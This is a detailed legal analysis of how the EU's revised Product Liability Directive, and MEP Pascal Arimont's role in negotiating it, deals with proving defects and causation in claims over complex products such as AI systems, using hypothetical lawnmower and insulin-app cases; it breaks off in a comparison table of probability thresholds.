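# Pascal Arimont on proving claims against complex products under the EU Product Liability Directive

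## Arimont's role and his position on the burden of proof

Pascal Arimont is a Belgian member of the European Parliament for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). From early 2023 until the plenary vote of March 2024, he negotiated the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (PLD), for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Vlad-Marius Botoş, a Romanian member of the liberal Renew group, did the same for the Internal Market Committee. As co-rapporteurs, they drafted Parliament's position and led its talks with the Council, which represents the governments of the member states.

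The PLD makes producers liable for damage caused by their defective products, including software such as AI systems. It replaces Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive). According to the European Parliament's tracking page, *New Product Liability Directive*, the new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so as of early December 2026 no court can have applied them yet.

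One of the hardest questions in the negotiation was how an injured person can prove a claim against a product as complex as an AI system. Arimont said little about this in his own name. The fullest account of his view is a statement he wrote with Botoş. The text Parliament later adopted is weaker evidence of what he personally wanted, because it was a compromise between its political groups.

### What the injured person must prove

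Liability under the PLD is strict, as it was under the 1985 Directive, so a producer owes compensation even if it took every reasonable care. The injured person does not have to prove fault, but carries the burden of proving the damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the evidence for any of these elements falls short, the claim fails.

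Damage is usually easy to prove, since hospital records or a repair bill will often do. The defect and the causal link are harder. Suppose a robotic lawnmower runs over someone's foot. An engineer can take apart a purely mechanical mower and perhaps find a cracked guard, but a mower that steers by a trained model may have no broken part to find. Its behaviour comes from numerical parameters set in training, which an update or further learning may have changed since the sale. The maker holds the test results and the training data. Even if the claimant shows that the model is bad at recognising feet, they must still show that this failing caused the injury, rather than a dirty sensor or the owner's own mistake. That requires someone to explain why the system acted as it did when the accident happened.

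The European Commission gave this difficulty as one of its reasons for revising the law. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022), which accompanied the proposal, described the burden of proof as challenging for injured people in complex cases, such as those involving medicines, smart products or AI-enabled products. The European Parliament (2023) agreed in its report on the proposal. Recital 30 (recitals are the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble) refers to the manufacturer's advantage in getting and understanding information. Recital 34 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. In the version that Parliament approved in 2024, summarised in Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products*, a court deciding whether a product is defective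 must also consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market.

### How often claims fail for want of proof

Parliament added two figures to recital 30 that were not in the Commission's draft. The first, which Parliament attributed to the Commission's impact assessment for the new law, is that difficulty proving the defect or its link to the damage accounts for 53% of rejected claims. The second, which it took from the Commission's 2018 evaluation of the 1985 Directive, is that around 60% of claims succeeded between 2000 and 2016. Parliament introduced the second figure with "on the other hand", apparently to qualify the first.

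The 53% is a share of failed claims and the 60% is a share of all claims, so the two figures do not conflict. If both described the same cases, about 21% of all claims (53% of the 40% that lost) would have failed on the defect or the causal link. This estimate is rough because Parliament gave no sample for the 53% in the recital.

The 60% success rate comes from a search by lawyers in the member states of the national case databases open to them. They found 798 claims over 17 years, of which injured people won 476. That is about 47 claims a year across 28 countries. The Commission warned that the count was probably incomplete because some countries have no public register, many lower-court rulings go unpublished, and settlements are often confidential. Even better databases would not include people who never claimed because they never found out what went wrong with a product. If weak evidence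 keeps people from claiming, proof could be a serious obstacle despite a 60% success rate.

The figures are close to useless for AI. Raw materials, medicines and vehicles made up 52% of the products in dispute. The research found only one case about new digital technology, in which a Bulgarian claimant sought roughly €800 for files lost from an external disk and could not prove that the files had been on it.

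BusinessEurope, the federation of national industry associations, interpreted the same evaluation differently. In *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (2023), it argued that 60–70% of cases are settled amicably, where evidence is no obstacle, and that problems of proof arise mainly with medicines and medical products. It concluded that the Commission had not justified easing the burden of proof and should first order further studies.

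The settlement share is about right. In the Commission's data, the parties negotiated directly in 46% of cases, used mediation or a similar procedure in 15%, and took other routes, such as a deal with the producer's insurer, in 7%. Courts resolved the other 32%. But the settlement share is weak evidence that claims are easy to prove. People settle based on what a judge would probably decide, so a claimant who cannot show a defect has little to bargain with and may get a poor offer or none. The number of settlements also doesn't show how much was paid. BusinessEurope attributed the entire 40% of lost claims to problems of evidence, while the figure in Parliament's recital would attribute only about half of them. BusinessEurope therefore made the problem look larger than Parliament did, probably without meaning to.

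The federation had a better point on AI. It accepted that the opacity of these systems may make it hard to assign liability, but called the concern theoretical because the Commission had found no court cases involving the problem. That was a fair description of the record in 2023, but the lack of cases is weak evidence that no problem exists, because by the Commission's own account most of these AI systems had not yet reached the market, and lawyers disagreed over whether the 1985 Directive covered software.

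### The case against a general reversal

Lawmakers can help claimants in several ways. The most drastic is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the producer must prove from the outset that its product was not defective or did not cause the damage. Under a rebuttable presumption, which is milder, the claimant must first establish certain other facts, and the court then infers the defect or the causal link unless the producer disproves it. Lawmakers can also let courts order the producer to hand over evidence while the burden of proof stays on the claimant.

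In the explanatory statement to the European Parliament's report, Arimont and Botoş acknowledged that injured persons and manufacturers could share the burden of proof more fairly, especially in technically or scientifically complex cases. They nonetheless opposed "a general reversal of the burden of proof", and proposed court-ordered disclosure and a case-by-case easing of what the claimant must prove.

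That passage contains no argument against reversal. Earlier in the statement, the co-rapporteurs discuss the law as a whole and call for a fair allocation of risk between injured people and companies, and for legal certainty for companies. They also warn that an excessive burden on companies could mean fewer innovative products in Europe, higher prices and less choice. These are probably their reasons for rejecting a reversal, though they do not say so.

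Fair allocation of risk is the best argument against a general reversal of the burden of proof. Strict liability already relieves the claimant of proving fault, which is often the hardest thing to prove, and in return the claimant proves the defect and the causal link. Under a general reversal, the producer would be liable without fault and would also have to disprove the defect and the causal link. This would apply to every product, including those where the claimant is at no real disadvantage, such as a badly made chair that the claimant has as evidence.

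The argument is much weaker when the product is complex. Parliament accepted, in recital 30, that unequal access to information can undermine the fair apportionment of risk. If so, fairness favours shifting the burden in those cases, though how far is an open question. A reversal confined to AI systems, or to products whose workings only the maker can inspect, would avoid the objection about chairs. The co-rapporteurs did not discuss that option. One objection to it is that the maker of a learning system may also be unable to explain a particular output, and would then lose cases it could not investigate. But the maker, unlike the injured person, can decide beforehand what the system records.

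Legal certainty is a more awkward argument for the co-rapporteurs. Reversing the burden of proof would be blunt but predictable, because every producer would know in advance that it had to bring the proof. The co-rapporteurs preferred a test that depends on a judge's assessment of how difficult proof would be for each claimant, which companies will find harder to predict. Legal certainty supports their position only if it means protection from claims that a company cannot answer, and that is the fairness argument again.

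The co-rapporteurs offered no figures to support their warning about innovation and prices, but it is plausible. About 79% of producers carry product liability insurance, so a heavier burden would probably raise premiums for most of them, and BusinessEurope made a similar prediction. Nobody in this debate showed how large the effect would be. Parliament seems to have recognised that this evidence was missing, because it asked that the Commission's later reviews of the law cover its costs to companies, its net benefit to consumers and the availability of insurance.

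These reasons support the co-rapporteurs' refusal to reverse the burden of proof for all products, but they do much less to settle how the rules should treat AI systems.

### What Arimont said in his own name

Arimont's press statements follow the negotiation closely and hardly vary. After the committee vote of October 2023, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products* quotes him, he said that the revised law aimed "like its predecessor" to strike a balance. On one side he put an effective instrument for the victims of defective products, and on the other the legal certainty that companies deserve in a fast-changing market. Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position* carries nearly the same sentence. (The agency also wrote that in AI cases the defendant would have to prove a defect highly probable. That is a mistake: the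 committees left the initial showing with the claimant.)

Arimont told BRF, the public broadcaster of Belgium's German-speaking community, that the draft covered software and AI. He said that as negotiator he had cared about balancing consumer protection with what manufacturers could put into practice. This emphasis on practicality differs slightly from an emphasis on legal certainty, and is perhaps more candid, but the BRF report does not mention proof.

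When Parliament and the Council reached their deal in December 2023, Arimont repeated his October wording, this time with "the right balance", in the European Parliament's *Deal to better protect consumers from damages caused by defective products*. In February 2024, after the committees approved the deal, Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs give green light to European Parliament/EU Council agreement* (2024) quoted him as saying that the law should be "equal to the challenges of the moment" for both consumers and businesses.

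Arimont was most specific about AI on 12 March 2024, the day of the plenary vote. In Parliament's press release, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), he said that under the law "defective software, apps and AI lead to liability", and that it also protects innovation by young digital companies. He made the same point in EPP Group's *Protect consumers from flawed and broken products* (2024), adding that companies would be liable for injuries caused by defects in such products. These remarks concern which products the law covers. A person hurt by an AI system can now bring a claim against its producer but still has to prove the defect and the causal link, and Arimont did not say how they could do so.

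The passage on proof in the EPP release comes from Andreas Schwab, who negotiated for the group in the Internal Market Committee. Schwab credited the law with "easing the burden of proof" for consumers, then added that, with strict liability already in place, the burden on companies "had to be limited to a reasonable extent". This is the plainest version of the bargain argument, and it fits the position Arimont and Botoş had taken jointly. It is good evidence of how the EPP's negotiators saw the matter, but it would be wrong to quote it as Arimont's own view.

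Very little of this record is specific to AI. The co-rapporteurs' explanatory statement mentions digital products, embedded software and complex cases in general, but never AI. The AI examples in recital 34 were already in the Commission's draft, and Parliament kept them. In recital 3, the Commission had written that difficulties in gathering evidence extend to claims about new technologies, "including AI". Parliament deleted those two words but left other references to AI in the same recital.

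The plan for a second law may be part of the explanation. In its December 2023 release, the European Parliament said that the planned AI Liability Directive, with fault-based rules for damage caused by AI, would also protect consumers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw that proposal. A person injured by an AI system who sues under EU liability rules will therefore depend on provisions that Arimont and his colleagues negotiated for all complex products.

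## The duty to disclose evidence

Article 9 of the PLD (Article 8 of the Commission's proposal) lets an injured person, such as the one hurt by the robotic lawnmower, obtain the maker's evidence during the lawsuit. It places a broader duty on the maker than Arimont and Botoş had jointly described.

### How disclosure works in court

To obtain disclosure, a claimant must already have gone to court. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires them first to present facts and evidence "sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The PLD does not define plausibility, but the rest of the procedure gives some idea of the threshold. The claimant needs evidence as well as facts, so an accusation alone is not enough. The threshold must be well below the proof needed to win, since a claimant who could already prove the defect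 would have little use for disclosure. It is presumably also lower than showing that a defect is likely, which the presumption for complex cases requires.

In the lawnmower case, medical records, photographs and a witness who saw the mower drive on without slowing would probably be enough. The claimant should not have to say which part of the software went wrong, since that is what they are trying to find out. But under recital 43, national law determines how specific a request for evidence must be, so one court may accept a request for all obstacle-detection tests while another requires the claimant to name particular documents.

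The defendant must then disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The PLD does not list what such evidence could include. For an AI product, operating logs could show what the sensors registered and what the software did just before the accident. The version history would show which model was running that day. Test reports could show how often the model failed to recognise a foot, and incident records whether other owners had reported the same failure. The logs would mostly help to prove the causal link, and the test reports and incident records the defect.

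A maker that kept no logs has none to disclose, but if the law required a logging function, its absence can lead a court to presume a defect. The maker may also have bought its vision model from another company, which keeps the training data. Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The claimant can partly overcome this by also suing the supplier, because the PLD makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable too. If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant may end up suing an importer that has hardly any technical evidence.

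Under recital 42, the defendant may have to create new documents by "compiling or classifying the available evidence", a rule that was already in the Commission's draft. A maker might have to search its customer support records and list every report of a mower that failed to stop for a person. The limit to available evidence is serious for AI, because many facts about a trained model are unknown until someone tests for them. If the maker never checked how the mower responds to bare feet in long grass, recital 42 does not oblige it to run that test. The claimant would have to pay an expert to do it, perhaps on a mower whose software has changed since the accident.

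The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, considering the legitimate interests of everyone concerned. These include protecting trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret, such as the design of a model. Evidence that contains trade secrets is not exempt from disclosure, but the court can restrict who sees the documents or attends the hearings, or allow access only to redacted versions. Under Recital 45, the court should consider the right to a fair trial and the harm that granting or refusing such protection would cause either side.

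### What Parliament changed

The Commission wanted courts to have the power to order disclosure, and the committees kept it as a power in Parliament's mandate, set out in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2023). The European Parliament's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023), a table of the three negotiating positions, shows that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, introduced the stronger wording "the defendant is required to disclose". The final law uses those words. A claimant who meets the conditions is therefore entitled to disclosure, whereas Parliament's "may order" could have given the judge more discretion.

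Parliament's additions helped both sides. One let the defendant request evidence from the claimant, which neither the Commission nor the Council had proposed. This helps producers and seems fair, since the claimant may have the mower and a record of which updates they installed. That record matters because a court can reduce compensation if the claimant negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the injury. The provision survived as Article 9(2), with the added condition that the defendant must show why it needs the evidence.

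Parliament also wanted Article 8 to require courts to prevent "non-specific searches for information", such as a demand for everything a company has on a product. This protection for defendants ended up only in recital 42, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but does not bind courts as an article does. A working paper from the Council of the EU shows that a Commission compromise put it there. Producers probably lost little, because a court that limits disclosure to what is necessary should refuse such a search anyway.

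The Commission's draft of the same paragraph required courts to consider the protection of both confidential information and trade secrets. Parliament deleted the reference to confidential information, which favoured claimants. Internal emails about a fault, for example, may be confidential without being trade secrets, so the deletion could have made them easier to obtain. The final law restored the reference. According to a Council of the EU note on the talks of 7 December 2023, Parliament accepted this but asked for the recital to clarify the term. Recital 42 now gives trade secrets and material covered by legal professional privilege as examples of confidential information.

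Producers also gained longer protection for their secrets. The article in the Commission's proposal covered confidentiality only during the proceedings, although the recital also mentioned the time afterwards. Parliament extended the article to cover both, and the final law kept this change. The longer protection matters to an AI company because its model design may still be valuable after the judgment. Parliament also wanted to require courts to take protective measures, but the final law only gives them the power to do so.

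The most useful addition for claimants was a duty to present evidence promptly and in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner". The final law weakened this duty by dropping the requirement of promptness and leaving the manner of presentation to the courts, which may require it to be accessible and understandable if they find the cost and effort proportionate.

Parliament's last addition to the article preserved national rules on disclosure before a lawsuit begins. The Council had wanted something similar, and the addition survived as Article 9(7). It helps only claimants in countries that have such rules. The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that recommends improvements to European law, had suggested extending disclosure to the pre-trial stage in its *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023), because people often need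 information to work out whom to sue and whether they have a good case. Parliament and the Council instead made it clearer that the claimant must already be in court. Someone injured by an AI product may therefore have to take on the cost and risk of a lawsuit before seeing any of the product's logs.

Parliament also proposed, in recital 30, that member states could let consumer protection bodies represent consumers in gathering evidence. This might have helped people who cannot afford a technical expert, but it is not in the final law.

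### The co-rapporteurs' narrower formula

In their explanatory statement, Arimont and Botoş wanted courts to be able to order the defendant to hand over any material "without which the claimant is unable to prove the claim". The Commission's draft, Parliament's mandate and the final law all cover the wider category of "relevant" evidence. Suppose the claimant has an expert's report that the mower often fails to recognise feet, and the maker has complaints from forty other owners. The complaints are relevant, but under the co-rapporteurs' test the maker could argue that the claimant can prove the claim without them. The test would also be hard to apply, because the court would have to decide which documents are indispensable when only the defendant has read them.

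The committees did not adopt this formula, although it appears in the same report as their mandate. It suggests that Arimont and Botoş would have accepted a narrower duty than the one the political groups agreed on. The evidence is thin, because the formula comes from a single sentence in a general statement and they may not have meant it as a legal test. A strict judge might still read "necessary" in Article 9 to mean much the same thing.

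The co-rapporteurs also wanted "special protection" for confidential information as well as trade secrets. On this point the final law is closer to their statement than to Parliament's mandate.

### The penalty for withholding evidence

If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The Commission proposed this rule, and neither Parliament nor the Council amended it in their negotiating texts. The European Law Institute called the sanction severe but expected it to make the claimant's right effective.

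The defendant can rebut the presumption. To do so, it would have to show that the product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, the law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *Proposed new disclosure obligations on alleged product defects for defendants*, a commentary on the Commission's draft. A manufacturer would probably need its own test results to show this, so it would gain little by withholding them.

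However, the sanction only creates a presumption of defect, not of a causal link. If a maker withholds the logs of an accident, the claimant might still have to prove that the defect caused the injury, and the logs may have been the best evidence of that. A separate presumption can cover the causal link if the injury is typical of the defect. The sanction also applies only to defendants. If a claimant withholds evidence, the consequences depend on national law.

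It may also be hard to tell whether a defendant is withholding anything. CMS, another law firm, noted in its commentary *New evidence law in product liability* (2025) that judges will have to distinguish claims that have no proof from claims whose proof exists but has not been disclosed by the defendant. This will be especially difficult with AI. A judge can guess that a connected mower keeps logs, but may never hear of an internal test that went badly.

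### Objections to disclosure

Some worry that people will bring speculative claims to search a company's files. Hogan Lovells thought the limits in the Commission's draft should prevent "fishing expeditions", and argued that disclosure should "mirror" the defect the claimant alleges. Under that rule, a claimant who blamed the mower's camera would not get the tests of its brakes. The PLD contains no such rule, and one would work badly for AI, because an outsider can often see only that the product did something dangerous. The rules already filter out weak claims fairly well, since the claimant must start a lawsuit and present some evidence, and the court can narrow the request.

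CMS compared the requirement to present evidence in an understandable form with American discovery, in which the parties exchange huge numbers of documents. The comparison is poor because the requirement concerns the form of the evidence, not its quantity. CMS itself considered the basic duty to disclose relatively close to existing French law.

The objection about trade secrets is harder to dismiss. Confidentiality measures reduce the risk of a leak but cannot remove it, and an AI company's most relevant documents may also be its most valuable. Redaction also creates a risk for the claimant, since it may remove what their expert needs. The best solution is probably to let the expert read the full file in confidence, which the PLD allows if the judge agrees.

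The most serious objection, at least for AI, is that claimants may not be able to use the evidence they receive. Millions of numerical parameters would mean nothing to most people, and even a specialist might learn little from them. CMS warned that producers may overwhelm claimants with huge amounts of material to avoid the presumption of defect. CMS expected lawmakers to reply that a court can order the defendant to make the evidence understandable.

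That is only a partial answer. According to CMS, independent experts have usually done this work until now, whereas the new rule gives it to the defendant, sometimes against its own interest. The defendant's summary may be clear but omit important information, and a claimant without an expert is unlikely to notice. The PLD makes no provision for paying that expert. Its drafters seem to have expected that disclosure would sometimes be insufficient, because the presumption for complex cases can apply even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence.

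## When a court presumes a defect or its causal role

When disclosure is not enough, Article 10 of the PLD helps claimants through rebuttable presumptions. In the adopted text, these cover the defect and the causal link, but not the damage.

Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an app whose machine-learning model recommends insulin doses based on her glucose readings, meals and past doses. One evening it recommends 12 units. She injects them, collapses with dangerously low blood sugar and spends two nights in hospital. Her doctor thinks 7 units would have been about right, but she had also gone for a long run that afternoon, and exercise lowers blood sugar too. The app counts as a product even if the model runs on the maker's server, and her hospital records prove the injury. She still needs to establish that the app was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

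### Broken safety rules and obvious malfunctions

The court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement, in EU or national law, meant to protect against the risk of the damage they suffered. Suppose the law requires dosing apps to block any dose above a ceiling set by the user's doctor. This patient's ceiling was 9 units, and logs disclosed by the maker show that an update had switched the block off. The rule exists to prevent overdoses, so the court must presume a defect, and she does not need to know why the model's output was 12 units.

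Breaching a rule on radio interference would not have the same effect, because that rule has nothing to do with overdoses. Departing from a purely voluntary industry standard would not have that effect either, though a judge might still treat it as evidence.

A maker that has broken a relevant safety rule will find it hard to argue that its product was safe, because a product that lacks the safety the law requires is defective. It has a better chance of showing that the breach made no difference. For instance, if the patient's ceiling had been 15 units, even a working block would have let the 12 units through.

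A product's lack of logging can trigger the same presumption. Under recital 46, a product breaches a safety requirement if EU or national law requires it to have a means of logging information about its operation and it has none. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on the safety of AI systems, sets such a requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. Without recital 46, a maker might do better in court if its product recorded nothing.

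The court's response therefore depends on why the evidence is missing. If the law requires the insulin app to keep logs and it doesn't, the court can presume a defect because of the breach. If the app keeps logs but the maker withholds them, the court presumes a defect because of the failure to disclose. If no law requires logs and the app never kept any, neither presumption applies.

A maker could object that logging duties exist to make accidents traceable and do not protect anyone from an overdose. The wording of Article 10 gives this argument some support, but it should probably fail. Although recitals are not binding, Recital 46 explicitly covers this case and would have almost no effect if courts accepted the objection. Logs also let a maker notice bad recommendations before one seriously harms someone.

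The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. A recommendation of 1,200 units of insulin would be similarly obvious, but 12 units is an ordinary dose for many people with diabetes, and only someone who knows this patient's needs can tell that it was too high for her. Many harmful outputs of AI systems look plausible, so the rule will probably help claimants less with AI than with bottles. The claimant must also first prove that the malfunction caused the damage.

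### From the defect to the injury

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect in question". Under recital 47, courts should decide what is typical mainly from similar cases. Low blood sugar is the best-known result of too much insulin, so the patient whose app had lost its dose block should have little trouble meeting this test. The first people hurt by a new kind of AI product may find it harder, because there will be few similar cases.

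The rule is also hard to apply when the maker withholds its logs. The court then presumes that the app was defective without knowing how, and nobody can say which injuries are typical of an unidentified defect. The court should instead ask whether the injury is typical of the defect the claimant alleges, here a tendency to recommend too much insulin. Otherwise the maker would gain by hiding the evidence that could identify the defect. The courts will have to decide whether to take this approach, and whether a defect they have only presumed counts as established.

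### The presumption for complex cases

Now suppose that the maker discloses everything and the app broke no safety rule. The logs show the model's inputs and its output of 12 units. The maker's own engineers cannot explain why the figure was so high, and the doctors disagree over whether the extra insulin or the afternoon run caused the collapse. Article 10(4), the presumption for complex cases, is meant for claims like this.

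The first condition is that the patient faces excessive difficulties, despite the disclosure of evidence, in proving the defect, the causal link or both, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity". In practice she should ask for disclosure before relying on the presumption, because otherwise the maker can reply that she caused her own difficulties.

National courts decide case by case what is complex. Recital 48 (recital 34 in the drafts) lists factors for them to consider. These include the technology used, such as machine learning, the nature of the product, such as an innovative medical device, how hard the data are to analyse, and how complicated the causal link is. The insulin app is highly complex by all of these measures. The words "in particular" also allow for difficulties other than complexity. For example, if the maker has overwritten the version of the model that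 the patient used, nobody can test it, and this could make proof excessively difficult even if the model was simple.

Recital 48 is unusually favourable to people with claims about AI. The claimant should argue that excessive difficulties exist but does not have to prove it. She need not explain the AI system's specific characteristics, or how they make the causal link harder to establish. The patient could point out that a trained model produced the dose, and that she has read the disclosed logs with an expert and they do not show why. Without this relief, proving the difficulty would require the very understanding of the system that she lacks.

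If she cannot prove the defect, she must then show that the app was likely to be defective. If she cannot prove the causal link, she must show that the defect is a likely cause of her collapse. Here she must show both. If everyone had accepted that the app was defective and disputed only the cause of her collapse, she would have had to show only the second.

When both conditions hold, the court "shall presume" the missing element. The judge has considerable discretion in deciding whether proof is excessively difficult and whether a defect is likely, but cannot refuse the presumption once they are met. The court therefore treats as fact something the patient has only shown to be probable.

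### How the maker can respond

The maker can contest the conditions. It might argue that proof is not excessively difficult, because an expert could run the logged inputs through the same version of the model and measure how often it recommends too much. This argument could help the patient if the patient's expert then runs the test and finds that the model often recommends too much. The maker might also accept that the case is complex but argue that a defect is unlikely, for example because the app performed well in clinical trials.

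If the court still presumes a defect or a causal link, Article 10(5) lets the maker rebut the presumption. The maker can rebut a presumed defect by proving that the app was safe enough, as it can after a failure to disclose. It could rebut a presumed causal link by showing that something else caused the collapse, such as a second injection the patient took by mistake.

A user's mistake will not always defeat her claim. Suppose the logs show that she entered 90 grams of carbohydrate for a meal that contained 30. Under recital 31, foreseeable use can include mistakes caused by a lack of concentration, so the court might find that a safe app would have queried the figure. The court could still reduce her compensation if her mistake amounted to fault.

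Rebuttal is hardest for a manufacturer that cannot explain its own model, as it would be under a reversed burden of proof. That result is consistent with Recital 32, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm.

The maker also has defences under Article 11, which it must prove. It cannot escape liability by showing that the model became defective after the sale if the cause was software within its control, which Recital 50 expressly extends to machine-learning algorithms. In most countries, it can still escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered even with the most advanced accessible knowledge. AI companies will probably try this defence, because nobody can test a model on every possible input. But the defence should fail if ordinary testing on patients who exercise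 would have revealed the problem, even if the company never ran such a test.

### What makes a defect "likely" in an opaque system

The main doubt about Article 10(4) is whether it gives enough help to the people it is meant for. The claimant still has to show that a defect is likely, even when nobody can see inside the product. If the patient cannot find out why the model recommended 12 units, she may also be unable to show that the reason was probably a defect.

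The definition of a defect concerns the product's safety, not its mechanism, so the claimant can rely on how the app behaves and does not have to find an error in the code. An expert can compare the app's recommendations with medical guidelines, and the complaints the maker discloses may include other users who collapsed after exercise. A recall can also count as evidence, although it does not create a presumption by itself. A later update does not prove that the earlier version was defective. The public is entitled to expect a high level of safety from a medical product of this kind, which makes it easier to classify a dangerous recommendation as a defect.

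This answer is good but incomplete. One bad recommendation does not show that the app is defective, because even an excellent system will sometimes be wrong. The court needs to know how often the app is wrong and how much error the public should accept, and may have no reliable figure for either. The court also cannot call the app defective merely because a competitor sells a better one. The problem is worse for rare failures, because the claimant may have no other victims to point to.

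The same difficulty affects the causal link, where the outcome can depend on the meaning of "likely". Suppose that 50 in every 10,000 users of the app collapse each year, compared with 30 in every 10,000 similar patients who do not use it. The app then accounts for about 20 of the 50 collapses, so with no further evidence about this patient, the chance that it caused her collapse is about 40%. She loses if "likely" means more likely than not, but wins if it means a substantial possibility.

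The PLD does not define "likely". Recital 48 contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national law often requires, so the threshold must be lower than that. The recital also describes the defect as "a likely cause", which may leave room for other causes, such as the run. But it would be odd for a court to presume a fact that was probably untrue.

The meaning of "likely" matters most in Ireland, where civil claimants generally win if their case is more likely than not. If "likely" sets the same standard, the presumption adds almost nothing for an Irish patient, except that the maker must disprove what she has shown. A German patient would gain far more, because German judges ordinarily have to be convinced that a fact is true. The Court of Justice of the European Union will probably have to define the word, and until it does, similar claims may end differently in different countries.

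A successful claim could make later ones much easier. Under recital 30, a court should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of a software version are normally identical, so one patient's win could help everyone who used that version. This would work less well if the app adapts to each user, because the copies would then differ.

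Businesses have the opposite worry. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German chambers of industry and commerce (DIHK) objected that the German rules on disclosure and its consequences contradict fundamental principles of civil procedure. They warned that companies would have to produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing for evidence. That is a real burden, but a careful maker of an AI product should have much of this documentation anyway. The objection also comes too late to change the basic rules, because Germany has to adopt them.

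Some politicians think the PLD leaves too much uncovered. In October 2026, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, including how to assign responsibility among the many companies behind an AI system. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split over reviving AI liability rules. A new law could help with harm the PLD does not cover, such as discrimination by an AI system, but a clear definition of "likely" might help the insulin patient more.

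### National law in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the national laws that put the directive into effect. After a correction to the original text, the new rules also cover products placed on the market on that day, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith.

Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by then. Twelve other countries had drafts, including Belgium, Arimont's home country, and seven had taken initial steps. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament, the Bundestag, passed the new act in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria's draft was open for consultation until 12 November, but on 4 December the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according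 to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

Germany's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), closely follows most of Articles 9 and 10 in its sections 19 and 20, but it treats the presumption for complex cases differently from the other presumptions. The presumption that penalises withholding evidence depends on a court order, so a maker gets a clear warning before risking it.

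For safety breaches, obvious malfunctions and typical injuries, the bill uses the ordinary German word for a legal presumption. For complex cases, it instead requires the court to proceed on the basis that a defect or causal link exists, which the section's heading calls an "assumption". The government explains that proof of probability is enough.

This wording could affect rebuttal. Someone who faces a legal presumption in a German court normally has to prove the opposite. If the rule for complex cases merely lowers the standard of proof, the maker of the insulin app might only have to raise enough doubt to make a defect seem unlikely, which would be easier than proving the app safe. Section 20 of the bill also omits the PLD's express right of rebuttal, perhaps because German procedural law already provides one for presumptions. A court that wants to follow the PLD closely would treat the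 assumption as a presumption too.

The German government seems to expect few disputes over evidence. It estimated that the disclosure rules would cost companies about €26,000 a year and the German states' courts about €35,000. A single expert report in an AI case can be expensive, so those sums would cover very few contested cases. Either the DIHK's fears are exaggerated or the estimate is much too low.

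According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish drafts describe the difficulties a claimant must face in less demanding language than "excessive". This wording could help the insulin patient, but it may not be lawful. Article 3 forbids member states to adopt stricter or more lenient rules than the PLD's unless the directive permits them to, and it contains no such permission for this threshold. Finland and Sweden could answer that their drafts only express the same test in their own legal language.

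Disclosure is less disputed, though the law will change more in some countries than in others. Some countries are writing new provisions for product liability claims, while others rely wholly or partly on their existing procedural rules. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the PLD goes beyond the document production that Belgian courts can now order.

People in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for the full benefit. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so an Austrian patient could not rely directly on Article 10 against the app's maker. Austrian judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the PLD as far as they can, but they could not apply a presumption that the wording of that law rules out. The patient might have a claim against the state for its delay, but she would have to bring another lawsuit.

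## How Parliament weighed consumer protection against industry's objections

To use the presumption for complex cases, a claimant must show that a defect or a causal link is "likely". During the negotiation, Arimont signed a statement that would have required a defect to be highly likely. He later voted for a mandate under which a defect only had to be possible.

### How the threshold changed

The Commission's 2022 proposal used "likely" as the threshold for easing the burden of proof. Arimont and Botoş were stricter in their explanatory statement, which the European Parliament printed with its October 2023 report. They wanted to ease the burden where one could plausibly presume that a defect was "highly likely" and that it was highly likely to have caused the damage. They also seem to have required this higher probability for both the defect and the causal link, even if the parties disputed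 only one. The word "plausibly" might have softened the test, but it also makes the sentence hard to interpret.

The Council kept "likely" in its position of June 2023. Parliament's committees chose "possible" in October, but Parliament dropped that word in the talks that followed.

Suppose the insulin patient and the app's maker now disagree only about whether the app was defective. The law sets no percentages, and a judge could rarely calculate one, but three hypothetical percentages show how much the wording matters. In the table, "likely" means more likely than not, an interpretation the Court of Justice has not yet confirmed.

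| Text | Test | Presumed at 20%? | Presumed at 60%? | Presumed at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2022 | Likely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Co-rapporteurs' statement | Highly likely | No | No | Yes |
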